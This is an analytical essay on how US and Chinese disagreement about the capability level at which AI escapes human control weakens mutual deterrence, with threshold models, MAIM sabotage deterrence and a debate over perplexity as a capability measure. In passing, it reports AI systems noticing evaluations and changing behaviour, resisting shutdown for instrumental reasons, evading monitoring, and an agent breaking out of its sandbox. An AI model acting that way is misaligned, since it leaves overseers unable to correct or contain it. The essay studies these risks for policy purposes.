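# How rival states' differing estimates of the AI danger threshold erode shared-fate deterrence

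## How a shared fear of losing control is supposed to restrain rivals

Shared-fate deterrence occurs when two rival states hold back because each expects to suffer if anyone, itself included, loses control of artificial intelligence (AI). Several writers on AI policy think this fear could keep the United States and China from racing to build the most powerful systems they can. They usually assume that both states think the danger begins at about the same point.

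Suppose two rival states disagree about how capable an AI system must be before its operators could lose control of it. An American company starts training a new model. Officials in Washington have seen the previous model's test results and expect the new one to be better at programming and research, and no harder to shut down. Officials in Beijing have seen much the same results, but they think a system that capable could escape its operators' control and kill people in both countries. Beijing protests, and Washington suspects a ploy to slow a competitor. Washington lets the training continue, and Beijing concludes that the American government is reckless. The roles could be reversed, and the same could happen between any two rivals.

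### Loss of control and where it begins

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer stop or correct an AI system that is causing great harm. Published definitions differ in emphasis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes systems that act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) requires a malfunction, which may be misalignment, where the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or an ordinary software failure. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that scientific review, lists abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans.

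Humans could lose control of an AI system without any malice on its part. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that training rewards a system for what it does, while its reasons for doing it stay largely unknown. A model can therefore behave well in training and pursue a different goal afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction and could harm people as a by-product. Rendall and his co-authors see early signs in existing systems: frontier models can often tell when evaluators are testing them, and sometimes adjust their behavior.

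The literature treats loss of control as most dangerous with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues compare humans trying to control a superintelligence that is determined to thwart them with small children trying to control an adult. Many writers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans in all areas, to come first and perhaps lead quickly to superintelligence. Humans could lose control before either arrives, because even a weaker system might escape correction if its operators had poor safeguards. Good safeguards might also keep a stronger system manageable.

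The danger threshold is the capability level at which loss of control would actually occur. Nobody knows where it lies, and the experts governments consult disagree widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome such as permanent loss of human control. At the pessimistic end, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon.

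### From a common danger to common restraint

The argument for shared-fate deterrence starts from the premise that an AI system that escaped its operators, unlike a missile aimed at an adversary, would harm the developer as well as its rival. Roussel and colleagues accordingly treat loss of control as a "public cost" that both bear. An interviewee in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss-of-control warning shots likewise says the threat is the same whichever nation builds the system.

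*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumption behind the usual case for racing to superintelligence is also a reason to fear losing control of it. People who want their country to build superintelligence first generally assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage. But a system able to overwhelm the armed forces of every great power could also overwhelm the state that built it. A decisive lead would also probably require a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals would keep pace or intervene if progress were gradual. A sudden jump would leave engineers the least time to work out new methods of control, making an accident more likely.

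So even a state that cares only about its own survival has a reason to stop below the danger threshold. It can also expect its rival to stop, because the rival's people would die too and they know it. If that holds, neither side loses much by holding back. Katzke and Futerman think that two states that recognized each other as rational would need little enforcement, because neither would have a motive to cheat.

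Shared-fate deterrence depends on an unstated assumption that both states place the danger threshold at roughly the same level. Without that assumption, a state can't infer its rival's restraint from its own. Because the rival also wants to survive, the state can expect it to stop short of the level the rival considers fatal, but not necessarily at the level the state itself considers fatal. In the case above, officials in Washington want to live as much as officials in Beijing do, and the training run still goes ahead.

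Some researchers come close to making this point. Roussel and colleagues note that states act on the losses they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible actors to disagree about what is safe. They warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all, so the least cautious actor decides whether it is taken.

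Nuclear weapons posed this difficulty in a milder form. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes that the United States showed the world at Hiroshima and Nagasaki that it could destroy cities. After that, no government had to estimate whether an atomic bomb would work. The danger threshold for AI has had no such demonstration, and a complete one would come too late for anyone to learn from it.

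### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state may hold back because it fears the catastrophe itself or because it fears what a rival might do to its AI projects. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on the second fear. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), as they called this deterrence regime, states threaten to sabotage any AI project that looks dangerous. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents the parallel to general readers, explaining that a state may decide not to pursue AI supremacy if it expects the attempt to be sabotaged.

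MAIM is meant to address two threats. A rival that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, or might keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. These outcomes are about equally bad for the other state. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an American superintelligence that escaped its makers could disempower both countries, which for China would be no better than American supremacy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also names the fears of subjugation by the other power and of danger to humanity from the technology itself.

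Delaney reduces the proposal to a chain of three claims, assuming for simplicity that the United States is in the lead: China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone has superintelligence, China therefore acts against American projects, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the chance of the first claim at about 70 percent and the chance of each later one, given those before it, at about 60 percent. That gives roughly a one-in-four chance that such action delays American AI development by six months or more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were more confident. They held that MAIM describes how great powers will behave by default, and that governments should work to make the arrangement more stable.

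Under the proposal, the threatened responses escalate roughly from covert interference to open cyberattack and, as a last resort, military force. Each step lets a state show that it is serious while leaving room to negotiate. If the threat works, states restrain themselves and no one has to carry it out. Critics doubt that the red lines can be clear enough, and some doubt that sabotage would succeed against a well-defended project.

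MAIM relies on both fear of the catastrophe and fear of sabotage to hold states back, but the two fears rest on different beliefs. A state that fears the catastrophe stops where it thinks the danger begins, and would have reason to stop there even if it had no rival. If it fears sabotage instead, it stops where it thinks its rival will act, even if it considers the rival's worries absurd.

Either fear can also exist without the other. If engineers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, the fear of catastrophe would fade, but a state would have as much reason as before to sabotage a project likely to give its rival supremacy. Barnett and Scher describe the opposite case, in which the United States and China somehow convince each other that neither seeks a decisive advantage, but still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons and build a misaligned system.

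Where the two estimates differ, a threat of sabotage might still restrain the less worried state, but only if that state knows its rival is afraid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that MAIM works without escalation only if the main players already share some basic beliefs. Each must think that pressing ahead carries a serious risk of sabotage or war, which depends mostly on thinking that its adversaries regard AI beyond a certain point as extremely dangerous or strategically decisive. If Washington takes Beijing's alarm for a bargaining tactic, it will discount both Beijing's warnings about AI and its threat of sabotage.

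### Why states approach the edge anyway

A common reply is that states will race regardless, because the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to reconstruct the case for racing, which they then reject. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is instead a trust dilemma, in which a state does better by racing only if the other side races too. The figures below are illustrative payoffs to a single state and can be compared only within a row.

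| Game | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, a state's best choice depends on the probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* exceeds one in nine. The exact fraction means little because the payoffs are invented, but the worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less assurance a state needs that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that methods of checking a rival's compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough. They also expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide, because it would need very large data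 centers.

They give racing alone a low value because they think even the winner risks war, loss of control, and a concentration of power that could end democracy at home. A state that considers the next level of capability safe would assign a higher value to racing alone to that level, perhaps high enough to make its own payoffs those of a prisoner's dilemma. It would then see little point in a rival's offer of mutual restraint. The risks of war and concentrated power might still hold it back, so part of the argument would survive, but fear of a shared fate would no longer be the reason for restraint.

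A state that fully believes in the danger may still go ahead. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds off, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese military supremacy, which it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. If it put the risk of going ahead at 30 percent instead, it would hold off.

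The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because the risk of extinction falls on everyone while the prize goes only to the winner. This seems too strong. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a high enough risk does stop the state, unless its leaders consider defeat worse than death or are nearly certain that the rival will go ahead. Still, leaders have accepted terrible odds before. AI Frontiers notes that during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of disaster at between one in three and even.

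Even a cautious government has reasons to move closer to the danger threshold, because more capable systems bring economic and scientific gains at every level below it. Supporters of rapid development also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report this argument but do not endorse the race it is meant to justify. Shared-fate deterrence gives a state a reason to stop before the threshold, but not much before it, so each government is likely to go about as far as it believes is safe.

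## Describing where each state thinks the danger starts

A government that calls a rival's AI project too dangerous is judging how capable a system must be before humans lose control of it, how capable the rival's project already is, and how much risk anyone should run. A dispute between two governments will sound much the same whichever of these they disagree about.

Four quantities are enough to describe such an argument. A state's threshold estimate is its belief about where the danger threshold lies, expressed as a range with probabilities. Its confidence is how narrow that range is. Position is how capable a given project is now, and the project's owner and its rival may judge it differently. Risk tolerance is the highest probability of loss of control that the state will accept. Estimates of the threshold or of a project's position can turn out to be wrong, but risk tolerance is a matter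 of values, so no test of an AI system could show that a government ought to accept a 5 percent risk rather than a 1 percent risk.

Whether an inspection would help depends on which of these is in dispute. Suppose Beijing objects to a new American model. If it suspects that the model is much stronger than the published test results suggest, an inspection might calm it. If it accepts the results but thinks a system that strong can escape its operators, an inspection will only confirm its fears. And if Beijing shares Washington's estimates but refuses to accept a 3 percent risk to its citizens' lives, an inspection can't resolve the disagreement.

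### The stopping line

Imagine that engineers could measure capability on a single scale. The units are invented and mean nothing outside the example. Each state thinks of the danger threshold as an unknown number on that scale and describes its belief with a bell curve, which has a center *m* (the most likely value) and a standard deviation *s* (the usual measure of spread). A smaller *s* means more confidence. The estimated probability that a system at level *x* has already passed the threshold is the share of the curve lying below *x*:

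risk at level *x* = Φ((*x* − *m*) / *s*)

Here Φ is the standard function for that share, found in any statistics table. The state's stopping line is the level at which this risk equals its risk tolerance. Solving for it gives:

stopping line = *m* − *z* × *s*

The number *z* depends only on the tolerance. It is about 1.645 for a tolerance of 5 percent, 2.33 for 1 percent and 1.28 for 10 percent.

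State A estimates the danger threshold at 100, with a standard deviation of 10. State B estimates it at 80, with a standard deviation of 5. Both tolerate a 5 percent risk of crossing the threshold. A's stopping line is therefore 100 − 1.645 × 10, or about 83.6, and B's is 80 − 1.645 × 5, or about 71.8. A is the permissive state and B is the cautious one. Each state has a tolerable zone below its line and a danger zone above it. The levels from 71.8 to 83.6 form the disputed zone, which A finds tolerable and B finds dangerous.

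Suppose A runs a system at level 78. A estimates the risk at 1.4 percent, comfortably within its tolerance, while B estimates the risk from the same system at 34.5 percent. Both states have done the arithmetic correctly, and they are equally willing to risk human lives.

Different values could produce a dispute as well. The table keeps both threshold estimates fixed and changes only the tolerance.

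| Risk tolerance | A's stopping line | B's stopping line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 76.7 | 68.4 |
| 5 percent | 83.6 | 71.8 |
| 10 percent | 87.2 | 73.6 |

A's line moves about twice as far as B's because A's estimate is twice as wide. If A tolerated a 1 percent risk and B 10 percent, their lines would be only about 3 points apart, and they might hardly notice that they disagree about the threshold. If those tolerances were swapped, the gap would be nearly 19 points. Differences in values alone would have to be extreme to close the original gap. A would stop at B's line only if it refused any risk above about 0.2 percent, and B would accept A's line only if it tolerated a 76 percent chance that humans had already lost the ability to control the system.

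A state's confidence matters as much as its central estimate. Suppose three states all think the threshold is most likely at 100 and all tolerate a 5 percent risk of crossing it. The stopping line is 91.8 with a standard deviation of 5, 83.6 with A's standard deviation of 10, and 67.1 with a standard deviation of 20, which is lower than B's line. So a government that is optimistic but very unsure has reason to stop before one that is pessimistic and fairly sure. Research can also make a state bolder without raising its estimate of the threshold. If A's scientists confirmed that the threshold is probably around 100 and merely narrowed the range, A's line would rise.

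The bell curve is a convenient assumption that makes these numbers look more precise than they are. When a state tolerates only a small risk, its stopping line depends on the low end of its estimate, the unlikely cases in which the danger comes early, where the state has the least evidence. If A conceded a one-in-ten chance that B's estimate was right and its own was wrong, its stopping line would drop from 83.6 to about 78.3, a shift of nearly half the width of the disputed zone.

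### Finding out what lies behind a stopping line

A rival can observe where a state stops more easily than why. A state that halts at 71.8 might be B, or it might be a state with A's estimate and a tolerance of 0.2 percent. Good evidence that the threshold lies near 100 would raise B's stopping point considerably but wouldn't change the other state's, since that state already believed the threshold was there.

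A rival trying to learn a state's threshold estimate would look at what the state forbids its developers to do and which test results its scientists say would make them halt a project. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than speeches, and two American companies took such actions in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) relays OpenAI's account that an AI agent broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks over concerns about AI improving itself. A rival still can't tell from a pause whether the developer thinks the threshold is close or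 is unwilling to take much risk.

Surveys of AI researchers forecast what will happen, but they don't locate the danger threshold. Roussel and colleagues use such surveys to support the assumption, in their model of the race, that a state which presses ahead runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The median forecast for human extinction in these surveys is often around 5 percent, while one earlier set of answers put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. Two researchers could both answer 15 percent and still disagree about the threshold, since one might think it is near but expect developers to stop in time, while the other thinks it is far off and expects nobody to stop. Experiments would do more to bring two threshold estimates together, particularly tests of whether models of known capability can evade monitoring or resist shutdown when given the opportunity.

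Governments rarely publish how confident they are in their estimates, and an official statement usually gives one view when the advisers behind it held several. A rival can partly infer a state's confidence from how widely those advisers disagree in print and how far the state's policy shifts after a surprising result, since a confident state will shift little. Confidence should grow if scientists come to understand why systems escape control, because they could then predict the threshold instead of extrapolating from weaker models. It is harder to determine how estimates should change as stronger systems run without disaster.

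A government's risk tolerance shows in how it treats other rare disasters, such as reactor accidents, and in how it weighs a catastrophe against the benefits of winning the AI race. Roussel and colleagues set the value of winning safely at 1 and the harm from losing control at *C*, which is as large as the state believes it to be. In the simplest case, where holding back is worth nothing, a state should accept a risk of up to 1 / (1 + *C*). A tolerance of 5 percent then means that the state considers loss of control 19 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Roussel and colleagues also cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That suggests the public has a low tolerance, though the government may not share it. Bargaining, pressure from voters or a change in what each side stands to gain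 might bring two states' tolerances together, but better measurements of AI won't.

Only a system's owner can test it, so a rival has to estimate its position. That uncertainty can cause a dispute, even though position looks like the easiest of the four to settle because the system already exists. If B knew for certain that A's project stood at level 70, it would estimate a 2.3 percent risk and have no complaint. If 70 is only B's best guess, with a standard deviation of 5, this uncertainty combines with B's uncertainty about the danger threshold and raises its estimated risk to 7.9 percent, which is above its tolerance. A's secrecy alone has then created a dispute over a level that both states would accept if B knew it for certain.

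### Perplexity as a measure of position

For some years outsiders judged how advanced an AI program was mainly by its computing power. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the emerging laws on advanced AI in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that bigger training runs would produce more capable systems. Developers were already finding other ways to improve them. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ computing operations each. Faisal notes that this was far below outside estimates. A rival counting chips would have misjudged how much each chip contributed to capability.

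On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a large language model predicts text it has not seen. It corresponds roughly to the number of equally likely continuations among which the model is choosing, so lower is better. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, also called pretraining loss. Perplexity reflects pretraining, the first of two main stages in building a model, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as programming and mathematics and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures to start the practice, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would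 give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, based a policy proposal on this measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of capability limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie or who would check compliance. They say only that the limit should depend on whether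 people can still monitor what the models are doing. Two parties could accept the same measure and still place the danger at different points on it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If nobody could do that for mathematics, a government should not be very confident about where on the scale loss of control begins.

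Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own curve and a list of objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it falls short as the basis for a limit, mainly because it misses what reinforcement learning adds. To show this, he compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single number. Faisal gives the figures for this comparison.

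| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The three models with nearly identical losses differ by 22 points in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability but not its maximum, and a worried rival needs to know the maximum. In the example, B might learn from a loss figure that A's project has reached at least 70, but B needs to know whether it could be at 78.

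In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress does not show up in perplexity. Ivanov estimated that the capability of models anyone can download still rose 52 percent as fast at a constant perplexity as at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

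According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Kaplan also argues that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss figure looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. A limit on pretraining would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what their makers intend. A state that adopted this measure to calm a rival might therefore end up with a more dangerous system at the same reported level.

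Loss is also hard to compare between developers, because each laboratory measures it on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan warns that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Don't Worry About the Vase makes a similar complaint about differences in how models split text into pieces, but still considers the figures useful for following one company's models over time. But OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A foreign ministry watching only that number would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had stalled.

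The disclosures did show outsiders something about Anthropic's position. Within hours of Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) described to Chinese readers three unreleased Anthropic models on the curve, dating from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the strongest Claude model then on sale, so anyone who had judged Anthropic's position by its public products had been underestimating it.

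### Where a single scale breaks down

Kaplan wants developers to track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research, alongside loss. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the numbers. These measures would describe position more fully, but they would replace one scale with several. A model can be very good at mathematics and bad at hiding its actions, so two models could both sit at 78 on the invented scale while one is nearly harmless and the other is close to escaping control. States that agreed on every measurement might still disagree about which ability matters most. If one drew its line at evading monitors and the other at automating research, their disagreement could not be described as a single disputed zone.

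Safeguards can move the danger threshold itself. Altman and Brockman expect their limits to loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A threshold therefore depends on both the system and the precautions around it. Suppose A's estimate of 100 already accounts for excellent monitoring that B has never seen. If A could convince B that this monitoring raised the threshold by 10 points, B's central estimate would become 90 and its stopping line 81.8, leaving a disputed zone less than 2 points wide. Most of the original disagreement would have been about A's monitoring rather than about AI. Differing trust in safeguards can also divide the states further. A government that trusts its own precautions and doubts its rival's will apply two thresholds, and may regard its own system at level 78 as safe but be alarmed by a rival's system at the same level.

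## Finding out what the United States and China believe, and whose view counts

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have published an estimate of the danger threshold, so a rival has to work from speeches, essays and the conduct of individual agencies. By autumn 2026, senior people in both countries were often speaking about AI danger, but mostly about whether it existed and seldom about how capable a system would have to be to cause it.

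### What American officials say

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused on winning a race with China, although it conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output.

On September 14, 2026, the Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that twelve days later, he compared those fears to climate change and other supposed hoaxes, and refused to put "brakes" on AI. He said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress while the country was far ahead of China.

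Trump's remarks are better evidence that he would refuse to regulate that month than of what he believed about the threshold. He was answering calls for regulation, and a president who wanted to keep a lead over China would have had reason to refuse them whatever he thought about the threshold. Taken literally, the remarks imply no stopping line, because a state that believed them would expect no level of capability to lead to loss of control.

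His position then softened. On October 4, as the Washington Examiner reported, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Officials in Beijing could infer from that condition roughly what Washington might give up for safety, but not the level at which it expects AI to become dangerous.

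Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards, according to B.T.'s *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026), he said that both leaders favored guardrails, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. A day later he promised "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). That post's title also quotes him as saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". If he meant that a system could be too capable to control, this was the closest he came to acknowledging a threshold, and he did not say where it might be.

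Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific about the meeting, describing an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule covers how armed forces use AI, and it applies equally to weak and strong systems. A model could escape from a civilian laboratory without either military breaking it.

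Foreign readers may also misread American statements because the Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence." Before a summit in Washington in September, Trump said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He meant that he expected no new guardrails, but a reader who took the term in its usual sense could think he was proposing a freeze on the most dangerous systems. The White House said that both leaders had adopted the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing said only that it "respects" the American choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

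### What Chinese officials say

Xi has said publicly that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse, according to the account of the September summit from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, repeats the point in one sentence. Xi did not say when control would be at risk, so State A and State B in the earlier example could both endorse his statement and still disagree about every system in the disputed zone.

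Chen Yixin wrote at much greater length. Chen is minister of state security, which makes him head of China's main civilian intelligence service, and on September 13 he published an essay on AI in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives the six risks that he identifies:

- deepfakes and automated rumor campaigns that threaten political security
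- AI-driven hacking, for which he names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as landmarks
- espionage and leaks of data through foreign AI products
- foreign controls on technology that hold back other countries
- strain on law and social order
- a transformation of warfare

Loss of control is not on the list. Chen comes closest under law and social order, where he mentions opaque algorithms and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible, but his concern there is accountability. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke points out that he never mentions human extinction, and that China had just dismissed a week of American warnings about it as "fearmongering".

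China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes Chen's proposals for a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and for more research into where AI development is heading. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he also calls innovation the primary driving force of AI policy and security its baseline requirement. But he does not say what the platform should treat as a warning.

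Chen's silence on loss of control doesn't prove that Beijing is unconcerned. A year earlier, in September 2025, bodies under the same internet regulator had issued the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles. He may have left the subject out because he disagreed, or because it was not his ministry's job.

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a starker warning of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs quotes Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, as calling this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others think the journal was giving its own view, and the article does not call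 for slowing down. The translation is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers read 智能爆发, the term rendered as "intelligence explosion," more loosely as "a burst of intelligence."

Of these official statements, the *Qiushi* article gives the most information about where danger starts. An intelligence explosion is usually understood to begin when AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better successors, which build better ones in turn. If the article uses the term in this sense, it ties the danger to a particular ability. But it gives no measure of that ability and no probability, so it falls far short of a threshold estimate.

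### What the laboratories say

Some Chinese companies are openly working toward AI that can improve itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, "a very plain idea". Concern about recursive self-improvement led to Anthropic's six-week delay in November. Either the companies disagree about how dangerous self-improvement is, or some are closer to it than others. Zhipu may be describing a modest level of automation that Anthropic passed long ago.

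jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, this would affect their threshold estimates directly. An engineer who expects AI to reach roughly human ability and then level off will see little chance of a system that humans cannot contain, however fast progress is this year.

The heads of the largest American laboratories sound more worried. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to The Straits Times. Their companies also publish safety policies with capability thresholds, which they have revised over time. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both presidents rebuffed the calls from American technology companies to slow down.

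Which country looks more cautious therefore depends on whose statements an observer compares. China looks more cautious if the observer compares Trump's September remarks with the *Qiushi* article, but the United States does if the comparison is between the two countries' laboratories. The two presidents look much alike in their refusal to slow down.

### Several ways to read Beijing's approach to AGI

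How much danger Chinese leaders see ahead depends partly on whether they expect AGI and are trying to build it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses four "lenses" to interpret what is happening in China. It concludes that no single lens fits and that China's approach is best understood as a "messy", still developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

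Other analysts commit to one reading or another. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the Chinese state has already written AGI into its modernization plans. Beijing and other provinces began including AGI in local initiatives in 2020, and in August 2025 the central government's "AI+" plan linked it to national targets. On this account, the leadership wants both sovereign control of general intelligence and AI throughout the economy, and sees each aim as reinforcing the other.

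Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that China's AI companies have different aims from the American companies racing to AGI, though they also want world-class models. The wording of official plans allows this reading, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and some local plans use it for ordinary computing infrastructure and applications. But the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI labs, has openly made AGI a goal.

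American Affairs describes further divisions among Chinese experts. Supporters of "embodied AI" tend to doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and look instead to robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. A government that agreed with them might consider a very powerful language model harmless but worry about a much less capable system that could run factories. The view with perhaps the most influence on policy is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Policymakers who hold this view may regulate AI strictly without ever asking how capable it would have to be to escape control.

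### What surveys can add

Surveys show a wide gap between the two publics, but in their views of AI products rather than of the danger threshold. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. About 83 percent of respondents in China agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States. With roughly 1,000 people in each sample, the 44-point difference is too large to be due to chance. However, Ipsos reached its Chinese respondents online, and they were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. People may also like AI products and still fear a system far more capable than anything on sale.

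The American poll that Roussel and colleagues cite had a more relevant question, and 64 percent of respondents opposed building superintelligence before it is shown to be safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, ran the poll of 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. It has no obvious Chinese counterpart, so we can't use it to compare the two publics.

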